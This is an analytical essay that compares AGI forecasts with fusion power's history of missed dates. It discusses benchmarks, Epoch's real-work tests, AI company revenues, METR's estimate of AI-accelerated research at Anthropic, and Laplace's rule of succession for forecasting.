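Open problems in mathematics provide better evidence than any of these tests, because a company can't train a model on an answer nobody has found, as it can on questions like those in a benchmark. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. A version of the generalised hypothesis, which includes the original, exists in Lean 4, a language that allows a computer to check every step. Fusion had no comparable result while its triple product was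 rising steeply, since no tokamak of the 1980s did anything useful that an existing power station couldn't do.

### Epoch's own work

Mathematics is unusual, however, because a proof is either right or wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work that is harder to grade. They gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The models had to find relevant background and use tools, as an employee would.

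The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Three weeks later, Hong (2026) tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 scored 82%, but GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, although the two have nearly the same score on Epoch's benchmark index. This 17-point gap suggests that benchmarks predict performance on this kind of work only loosely, much as the triple product only loosely predicted gain.

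No model in the November test met Epoch's standard for an employee, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve by checking their own work.

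Epoch is one small organisation, and its staff chose the tasks, set the standard and marked the work. Research may be harder to automate than most office jobs, so a model that fails this test could still do well at other work. The test is useful because its tasks are based on what an employer needs, whereas most benchmarks are limited to what a computer can grade. Hong and colleagues give that limit as one reason why AI has mastered benchmarks faster than it has affected the economy. They also say that test designers often focus on the current limits of AI and pay less attention to human performance, and that developers sometimes train models for particular tests.

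In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his job and found that AI failed every task. He expected that to change by the end of the decade.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, all at Google, arranged the questions in groups of four similar ones.

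The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and similar questions, the average fell to 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

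Much of the fall to 85.8% comes from requiring all four answers to be right. If the answers are independent and each is 97% likely to be right, the chance that all four are right is about 89% (0.97⁴). The stricter score therefore mostly reflects the compounding of a 3% error rate, rather than a separate weakness in the best models. A job with 23 such steps and no chance to correct mistakes would fail about half the time, which helps to explain why models that can prove theorems still struggle with some long but ordinary tasks.

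Kelly and colleagues also chose their starting questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so the exam probably overstates how often models get ordinary easy questions wrong. Its results still contradict Mollick (2026), who wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published two weeks earlier, that the model's unevenness was no longer a matter of simple errors. That may be nearly true for tasks based on text, but it isn't yet true for tasks that require looking closely at a picture.

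### Finish lines

Fusion has a known physical threshold, while there is no agreed point at which an AI system's work amounts to AGI. But the useful work AI does can be measured directly, whereas fusion has only weak measures of whether a machine would make a good power station.

| Measure | Finish line | Main things it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Triple product | About 5 × 10²¹ for a power plant | Engineering, fuel supply, cost |
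| Scientific gain | About 20 with magnets, 100 with lasers | Electricity use, engineering, cost |
| METR's time horizon | None agreed | Work outside software, high reliability |
| Benchmark scores | Usually 100%, with no agreed link to AGI | Open-ended work |
| Epoch's work test | Epoch's standard for employees | Most other occupations |
| Humanity's First Exam | Consistent success on every question | Difficult or lengthy work |

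Fusion forecasts were inaccurate even though physicists knew what a reactor had to achieve. The British physicist J. D. Lawson worked out the basic conditions for a useful reactor in 1955, so physicists in 1969 could have calculated that T-3's triple product was about 250,000 times too low for a power plant. They could not have calculated how long it would take to close that gap. The triple product also doesn't measure problems with materials, tritium or the price of the electricity, which would remain even if a reactor reached 5 × 10²¹.

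AGI forecasters can't calculate how much progress remains before AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part score sets AGI at 100%, but few others have adopted it. METR's time horizon could reach a working year while models still made mistakes that no employer would accept, or companies could automate most office work while the horizon was much shorter. Forecasters can use a six-month doubling time to predict a date only after deciding how many doublings AGI requires.

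Assessments of the same model differ widely. Mollick defines AGI as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. This definition deliberately excludes most whole jobs. Hong found in the same month that Fable 5.2 did not meet the standard for an Epoch employee on a single task. Both judgements can be correct, because Mollick asked about expert performance on separate tasks and Hong asked whether Epoch could accept the finished work.

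## Differences in usefulness, speed of testing and finish line

A fusion machine that falls short of break-even has no electricity to sell, but AI developers earn billions of dollars from models that fall well short of AGI. They can also test a new design within months and use the result to help build the next one. These advantages give AGI a better chance of arriving on schedule than fusion had. However, AGI has no finish line as clear as connecting a fusion plant to the grid.

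### Paying for unfinished AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Blake's *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (2026). That revenue is more than all the companies in the latest fusion industry survey have ever raised from investors. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate (recent sales scaled to a full year) was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

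OpenAI's run rate is about $50 billion, but OpenAI counts its sales differently from Anthropic, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole $100 and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made this way. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's run rate would be about $70 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined run rate at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

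Revenue matters to this comparison because a shortage of money explains perhaps half of fusion's delay since 1976. Congress could cut the fusion budget without any customer losing a service. If Anthropic misses a date for AGI, its customers will still pay for Claude to write code, and that money will help fund research.

Those payments don't show that AGI is close. Search engines have been enormously profitable for decades without matching people at most intellectual work, and the same could be true of AI models. But customers want models that make fewer mistakes and finish longer jobs, and AGI would have to do both. Developers can therefore earn more by moving roughly toward AGI, at least until their models are good enough for their customers.

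AI spending, too, still depends on expected future returns. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, although $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting adjustment. Judging by the remaining $8.3 billion, revenue covered about two-thirds of its costs. Investors have supplied $141.1 billion so far, ten times the fusion industry's total.

Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year, or a third more than its current revenue run rate. The company has told investors that its growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. OpenAI's growth may already have slowed. Its run rate stayed at $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, and its quarterly performance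 was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

Two months of flat sales are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. If sales did stop growing, though, developers would have to cut spending or persuade investors to cover the gap. Spending cuts could push back AGI dates, as they did fusion dates in the 1980s.

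### How long a test takes

ITER will take 28 years from the construction agreement to first operation and cost more than €20 billion. Training an AI model is far quicker and cheaper. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure covers all stages of training, though a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

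Anthropic hasn't published the cost of a run that size, but it is possible to estimate one. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose it achieves 40% of that in practice and costs $3 an hour:

- 10²⁶ operations / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 70 million chip-hours
- 70 million chip-hours / 50,000 chips ≈ 58 days
- 70 million chip-hours × $3 ≈ $200 million

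ITER's construction budget would pay for about a hundred such runs. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed runs and the many smaller experiments that come first, so developing a model costs much more than its final training run.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to fusion. A training run is more like a single shot on an existing fusion machine than like building one. The AI equivalent of building the machine is building a data centre, which can cost billions of dollars and take years. But a developer can use the same data centre to train a completely different model design the following month, whereas a fusion lab can't use a tokamak to test laser fusion.

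More groups can also afford to repeat an AI result soon after someone achieves it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an Epoch AI study funded by Google DeepMind, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes a $200 million training run today would cost about $33 million in a year and less than $6 million in two. Private fusion companies, by contrast, were still far from matching TFTR's 1995 triple product thirty years later.

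Small AI groups don't get the full benefit of better algorithms, because many improvements help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might be only 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵, so a university that tested it in a small run could easily dismiss it.

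Testing could become slower for the leading developers too. For years, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year. Limits on money, electricity and chip production make that pace hard to sustain much beyond 2030. If the next improvement then required a much larger data centre, AI developers would face a problem closer to fusion's, where researchers have to build one big machine at a time.

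Finding out whether a model is useful also takes much longer than training it. In 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR started a new trial but could not get reliable results, partly because developers had come to depend on AI and refused to work without it for comparison (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). Developers had moved on to newer models before researchers could establish how much the old ones helped.

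### AI's contribution to AI research

Results from one fusion machine help engineers design the next, but the machine doesn't do any of their work, whereas AI now does a good deal of its own engineers' work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's software, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because counting lines of code ignores their quality.

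Kwa, a METR researcher, considered what the eightfold figure would mean if work other than coding were the bottleneck. If engineers once spent half their time coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, then even instantaneous coding would let them finish only twice as many projects and so produce only twice as much code. An eightfold increase means that either the other work is a less rigid limit or much of the extra code is less valuable. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

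METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on staffing, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

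The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also cut from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's access makes its judgement more credible than a company announcement, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

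If the estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra also works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

1. A model's capabilities depend on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
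2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each. To go two to three times as fast with the same computing power, researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work.
3. The easiest improvements come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra therefore guesses that the speed-up in researchers' work is now about tenfold.

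Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold. This adds only a little support, because self-reports can be unreliable. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

The first step depends on how much of normal progress comes from algorithms. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to an algorithmic share of two-thirds to a half. A month later, Kaplan wrote that algorithms had dominated recent growth in capabilities. If their share were 80%, they would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast, and the second step would give a fivefold speed-up in researchers' work.

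Others dispute how much of the acceleration AI caused. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but that does not cover compute used for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

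The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of comments that began that year. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason before answering. AI coding assistants were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether this was just a later effect of the same training method. If so, the doubling could be a one-off gain, and it would give less reason to expect further acceleration.

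METR obtained a lower figure, 1.4, when it included other companies, which fits this explanation. METR may have ruled it out using the evidence that Anthropic removed, but the public can't tell. The public evidence for a real acceleration at Anthropic is stronger than the public evidence for any particular cause.

Forecasters had mostly expected less. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written earlier in 2026, Todd thought AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. After METR's report, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data to near-full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. That extrapolation assumes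 the trend continues, as a forecast from fusion's triple product would have in 1995.

Several things could interrupt the trend. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed much of that analysis too. The improvements that help only in large runs would also be less useful if computing power stopped growing. Davidson expects this effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithms' progress every few months, too short a time for growth in computing power to inflate the results much.

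If AI models sped up AI research even modestly, AI would differ from fusion, whose researchers have had no comparable help from their own machines. The forecast date for AGI would also be less likely to keep slipping at a constant rate. Better models could bring AGI sooner than past progress suggests, unless new ideas become harder to find as quickly as the models improve.

### Choosing when AGI has arrived

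A fusion company can word its targets vaguely, as Helion did, but engineers can still measure whether its plant sends more electricity to the grid than it takes. An AGI forecast has no equivalent test. Someone who predicted AGI for 2026 could claim success by citing AI's recent mathematical proofs, while a critic could call the forecast a failure because no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. If AGI requires OpenAI to make $100 billion in profits, it hasn't arrived, because OpenAI's annual revenue is about half that.

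Forecasters can hide a missed prediction by adopting an easier definition of AGI. Sceptics can ask for something harder each time AI passes a test, which makes AGI seem to recede even while the technology improves.

Writing down a definition in advance would help, but even one with a number in it may not settle the matter. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, a model crosses it under two conditions:

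- Overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The cause is plausibly the automation of research, not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought it already had. But METR's central estimate is almost exactly the required doubling, its lower estimates fall well short, and Tadepalli and nostalgebraist dispute the cause. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

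This threshold is much narrower than AGI, and the people arguing over it had unusually good data, so a dispute over AGI itself would probably be worse. One reason, according to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), is that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, whereas each degree of temperature represents the same increase in heat. A ten-point rise on a benchmark might be a small improvement or a very large one, so the two sides could not agree on how much AI had improved.

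### Whether AGI is at least as far away as fusion

The LessWrong post *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* draws the opposite conclusion from these differences. It probably dates from around 2020, since it puts fusion at least 15 years away and cites ITER's old target of 2035. It compares the two technologies on three points, some of which have since changed.

| | Fusion, according to the post | AGI, according to the post | Position in December 2026 |
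|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Scientists fully understand the physical laws | Nobody agrees on the underlying rules | Mostly unchanged |
| Route | Scientists agree that an existing blueprint will work | Existing designs will not work, however large they become | Much less clear for AGI |
| Funding | Tens of billions of dollars | Tens of millions for the largest projects | Reversed |

From this, the author concluded that AGI was no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away.

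The funding premise has changed the most. One commenter had already objected that ITER's cost should be compared with everything AI researchers spent on chips over a similar period, not with the cost of training one model. The same commenter also argued that funding reflects what politicians and the public believe, which reveals little about the technology. That objection now applies equally to treating Anthropic's $141.1 billion as proof that AGI is near.

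The premise about fusion's route was questionable from the start. A commenter denied that scientists agreed tokamaks would provide useful energy. The author replied that about 99% of people who had studied fusion thought a tokamak could exceed a gain of 1 with current technology. Both could be right, because reaching a scientific gain of 1 is far easier than building a useful power plant.

The author's premise about AGI was that developers couldn't reach it by making existing designs larger. Developers have since made enormous progress, but Kaplan's account suggests that better algorithms contributed more than scale did. The author may therefore have been right that the designs of 2020 needed more than scale, but wrong about how hard the improvements would be to find.

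Of the premises, the one about theory has held up best, though it gives the conclusion the least support. As one reply pointed out, known physical laws let researchers rule out approaches that can't work. But fusion researchers could not use those laws to predict how turbulent plasma would behave, or how long it would take to build a machine that could control it. AI developers also lack a full theory of their systems, but they can test an idea in weeks.

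Another commenter doubted that any of the three points was a good guide to which technology would come first. In the 1930s, Hitler planned a European railway network with tracks three metres apart, about twice the standard width. It needed no dramatic new technology, but nobody built it, while smartphones arrived without such a plan. Two examples can't show how often understood and well-funded projects fail, though fusion is another long-planned technology that is late.

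One commenter thought that fusion experts usually expected progress too soon and AI experts too late. The author replied that people had been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century computing pioneer. The evidence supports both claims, but for different periods. Many early AI pioneers named dates that passed without human-level AI, while researchers surveyed since 2016 have more often been too cautious.

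One more reply compared AGI to a nuclear bomb. Controlled fusion is hard because engineers must keep a reaction going without letting it cool or damage the machine, whereas AGI might sustain itself once someone achieved it. The same commenter countered that stars have sustained fusion for billions of years, while nobody has observed intelligence anywhere except on Earth. The bomb comparison concerns what would happen after AGI arrived, so it does little to help predict when it will arrive. METR's results are more relevant because they suggest that AI can speed up its own development before it reaches AGI.

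The author also gave fusion less than even odds of achieving "positive energy" by 2035. If the phrase means scientific gain, the National Ignition Facility has since achieved it, but ITER's main experiments have been delayed to 2039.

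## How far fusion's record should change an AGI forecast

Fusion's missed dates could push an AGI forecast later in two ways. They are evidence that experts who expect a breakthrough soon are often wrong, which is a reason to trust AGI insiders less. They are also evidence that very ambitious technologies take a long time, whatever experts say. A forecaster can use probability theory to roughly estimate both effects, though the estimates depend heavily on a few guesses.

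### When a constant wait is reasonable

For some events, the correct forecast is a date that recedes by a year every year, even though this looks like bad forecasting. An atom of the radioactive metal promethium-145 has the same chance of decaying each year however long it has already lasted, and such atoms last about 25 years on average. A physicist who had watched one for 50 years would still expect to wait about another 25.

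Suppose fusion power also had a constant chance of arriving each year, with an average wait of 30 years. The chance of no arrival in 70 years would be:

e^(−70/30) ≈ 0.10

An outcome with a 10% chance is unlucky but not extraordinary. However, physicists know how fast promethium decays because they have measured huge numbers of atoms, and forecasters have no comparable number of fusion programmes to study. A forecaster who initially thought average waits of 30 and 100 years were equally likely should have changed their mind after 70 years without a plant. That result is five times as likely if the average is 100 years (50%) than if it is 30 (10%), so they should now be 84% confident in the longer average. Their expected wait would have grown from 65 years to 89. It is therefore reasonable to keep forecasting the same remaining wait only if there are good grounds for the estimated yearly chance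 of success.

Fusion's official dates were a different kind of forecast. The 1976 American plan was a sequence of machines with a year for each, so the remaining wait should have shrunk whenever engineers finished one. Missing such a schedule by decades is also harder to excuse as bad luck. If fusion needed three successive stages, each with a constant yearly chance of success and an average length of ten years, the average total would still be 30 years. But the chance of still being unfinished after 70 years would be only 3%:

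e^(−7) × (1 + 7 + 7²/2) ≈ 0.03

The 3% figure assumes that the stages' delays are independent. Fusion's delays often had a common cause, such as a budget cut, so a very long overrun is more likely than that.

The same distinction applies to AGI. A forecaster waiting for one undiscovered idea can use the promethium defence, but not a company that has published a schedule of models and data centres leading to AGI by a certain year.

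### As many years away as the programme is old

In Turchi's version of the joke, he recalls that the reactor was 10 years away when the fusion programmes were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20 years old. He calls this a problem in which "the only time scale is the elapsed time". Taken literally, it means a slip rate of 2, because each passing year also adds a year to the wait, so the predicted date moves two years later. Fusion's official dates have not receded that fast overall, but someone who knew only the age of the fusion programmes would make almost exactly the forecast Turchi describes.

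The calculation uses the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance of an event from its past record alone. Laplace's example was whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule begins from complete ignorance, with every possible yearly chance between 0 and 100% equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). To find the chance of *m* more years without success, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

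(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After *n* years of failure, the median further wait is *n* + 1 years, which is 31 years after 30 years of failure and 61 years after 60.

Fusion research has gone 75 years without producing a power plant, counting from 1951, when Spitzer founded Princeton's programme. The rule gives a 50% chance of a plant by 2102 and only a 16% chance by 2040, the year forecasters have recently favoured for a demonstration plant.

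Laplace's rule has a flaw that Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate with earthquakes. Suppose a region has had none for a decade. Treating the decade as a single trial gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade, but treating it as ten yearly trials gives 52%. The choice of unit should make no difference. Their corrected formula for the chance of no success in the next *t* years, after *T* years without one, is:

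1 / (1 + *t*/*T*)

The median further wait is now exactly *T*, as in Turchi's remark. A forecaster using the formula would have to allow another 675 years to be 90% sure of seeing a fusion plant.

### Laplace's rule applied to AI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, made the same calculation for AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2020 researchers had failed for 64 years, and the rule gave a 20% chance of success by 2036:

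1 − 65/81 ≈ 0.20

Repeating the calculation at the end of 2026, after 70 years of failure, gives a 12% chance by the same deadline and even odds by 2097. The estimate has fallen by eight percentage points during six years in which AI went from struggling with school mathematics to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis. A year of spectacular progress counts the same as a year with every laboratory closed, because the calculation leaves out how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving and how many people are working on them.

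Davidson thought the 20% was too high, for a different reason. Laplace's rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten, and ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. After looking at how long other technologies had taken, he lowered the first-year chance to 1 in 300. That reduced the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%.

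Davidson then measured effort in other ways, since a year with far more researchers or computing power should offer more chances of success. Counting computing power instead of years raised the central estimate from 4% to 15%. He combined several approaches to reach an overall figure of 8%, and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

In Davidson's model, decades of failure make little difference to the forecast. If the chance of AGI in the first year was 1 in 300, then 64 years without AGI lower the annual chance only to 1 in 364. A sceptic who gives AGI a 2% chance in the next decade is therefore relying mostly on the belief that AGI was always going to be extremely hard, and only slightly on the failures since 1956.

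A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the model useless because AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial" that anyone could give a probability. Davidson argues that the trials needn't be real. When he modelled AGI as a series of steps instead, the yearly probabilities came within a factor of two of his original ones after a few decades. That answers part of the objection, but the starting figure of 1 in 300 is still a guess, and Davidson calls his arguments for it "fairly weak".

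Laplace's rule is most useful to people who know almost nothing else about the question. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that nobody who understands how the Sun works should use the rule to predict the sunrise. The rule can also do badly when circumstances change, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. The problem had been open since 1859, so at the start of 2026 Sevilla and Erdil's formula gave about a 0.6% chance that someone would solve it that year.

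One such surprise doesn't refute the rule, because mathematicians have many open problems and some are bound to be solved in any given year. *An in-progress experiment* describes a better test, in which the author would count how many of a set of open conjectures had been resolved after three, five and ten years and compare the total with the rule's prediction. If AI now resolves a large number of them, the prediction will fail because mathematicians have a new tool, which no one could have foreseen from the record of past failures.

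### What it is worth when experts say "soon"

The other way to use fusion's record is as evidence about experts. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, then learns that experts say it will. Suppose also that experts would say this 90% of the time if AGI were that close, and 60% of the time if it weren't, which is their false-alarm rate.

In 1,000 situations like this, AGI would arrive within ten years in 100, and experts would say "soon" in 90 of those. It would not arrive in the other 900, but experts would say "soon" in 540. The chance that they are right is therefore:

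90 / (90 + 540) ≈ 14%

With a false-alarm rate of 20%, they would wrongly say "soon" only 180 times, and the chance would be 90/270, or 33%.

| Chance before hearing from the experts | With 20% false alarms | With 60% false alarms | With 90% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 14% | 10% |
| 50% | 82% | 60% | 50% |

In the last column, experts are equally likely to say "soon" whether or not AGI is close, so their opinion doesn't change the forecast. Even a terrible record therefore only returns the forecaster to the starting figure of 10%. A sceptic who wants to go lower needs another reason, such as evidence that technologies of this kind usually take longer.

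Fusion's record is a reason to assume that forecasters often say a technology will arrive soon when it won't, but how often depends on what "soon" means. Fusion insiders usually put a demonstration plant 20 to 35 years away. Promises of a plant within about ten years came mainly from forecasters in the 1950s and from recent private companies. The record therefore counts most directly against the forecasts of AI company leaders, who, like those private fusion companies, name near dates while raising money.

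AI researchers as a group have a different, more cautious record. In the 2016 survey, the date by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving was decades away, and they were right not to expect it within ten years. This is only one correct forecast, but it suggests that their false-alarm rate for ten-year forecasts is fairly low. In 2023, their even-odds date was still more than 20 years away, so they were not predicting that AGI would arrive "soon" in the sense used here.

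Fusion is also only one case. Suppose a forecaster had already studied ten technologies that failed to arrive within a decade, and experts had predicted that four of them would arrive in that time. Adding fusion as a fifth false alarm would raise the false-alarm rate from 40% to 45% and lower the chance of AGI within ten years from 20% to 18%. Fusion would change the forecast more for someone who had studied no other cases. Under Laplace's rule, their estimate of the false-alarm rate would rise from one-half to two-thirds, and the chance of AGI would fall from 17% to 13%.

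Ten AGI insiders who all say "soon" may provide little more evidence than one, because their forecasts are far from independent. If they were independent, with a false-alarm rate of 60%, their agreement would raise the chance of AGI arriving soon from 10% to about 86%. Fusion physicists in the 1950s made a shared mistake about how plasmas behave, and asking more of them would not have exposed it.

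### Choosing the comparison fairly

People compare AGI with fusion partly because fusion is famous for being late. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) calls the joke about fusion "harsh but fair" and says the same could apply to AGI. People soon stop joking about a technology that missed its dates once it succeeds. Turchi remembers people saying electric rocket propulsion was always 30 years away, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it. He attributes its success to frequent tests with short turnarounds, which fusion researchers have mostly been unable to afford.

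Other achievements arrived far earlier than experts expected. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it needed about three. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, was settled two months after Navier–Stokes. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a Lean proof 17 million lines long. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs and announced the next day that every step was valid.

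But choosing this proof as an example because it came early is no fairer than choosing fusion because it is late. Spectacular successes attract attention too. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether the proof was the beginning of superintelligence. Forecasts that turn out about right, such as most of the 2025 test-score predictions that Epoch AI checked, are easier to overlook.

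One way to avoid picking cases by their outcome is to write down the questions first. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict developments in several fields, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes large errors in opposite directions:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | What happened |
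|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

On all three questions the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI in mathematics but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. A general rule of discounting enthusiastic insiders would therefore have made the mathematics forecast worse. Three questions are too few to establish a law, but fusion looks more like hydrogen and carbon capture, which came late, because it also requires companies to build expensive plants.

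However, the Olympiad is a test with marked answers. None of these results shows whether forecasters also underestimate how soon AI will be able to do whole jobs, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI.

For a wider comparison, Davidson's supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists successes, including nuclear power, antibiotics and flight, that took 78 years on average. By that standard neither fusion, at 75 years, nor AI, at 70, is late yet. But the average combines times measured between very different milestones. Nuclear power took 21 years from a gap in basic physics to a working plant, while the steam engine took 148 years from its first commercial use to supplying 80% of America's power. Davidson also chose the examples because they succeeded, which is partly why he cut his estimate of AGI's yearly chance by two thirds.

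A fair list would include everything that serious researchers were trying to build at some past date, whether or not it worked. Davidson tried something similar for 2020. He supposed that researchers were then pursuing ten transformative technologies and judged that fewer than one in twenty would arrive within a decade, which implied that AGI's first-year chance was at most about 1 in 100. He put little trust in the exact numbers.

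Even with a complete list, forecasters would have to decide which entries resemble AGI. Mathematical conjectures, for instance, have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. In Davidson's model, the most optimistic of his comparisons with other technologies gives AGI a 12% chance by 2036. The lowest figure he thought defensible gives 0.5%, so two honest forecasters can differ by a factor of more than 20 before they look at any AI models.

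### The best case for each side

A sceptic can doubt AGI insiders' dates without thinking the insiders foolish or dishonest. Fusion physicists were neither, and they knew what a reactor had to achieve, but they still missed by decades because each solved problem exposed another that their measurements had not covered. AI developers have no comparably clear target, so they could be further from AGI than they think even while every benchmark improves. They also have more money at stake. On this view, forecasters should ignore the developers' dates, start from a low probability such as Davidson's 8%, and raise it only when AI systems can reliably do whole jobs.

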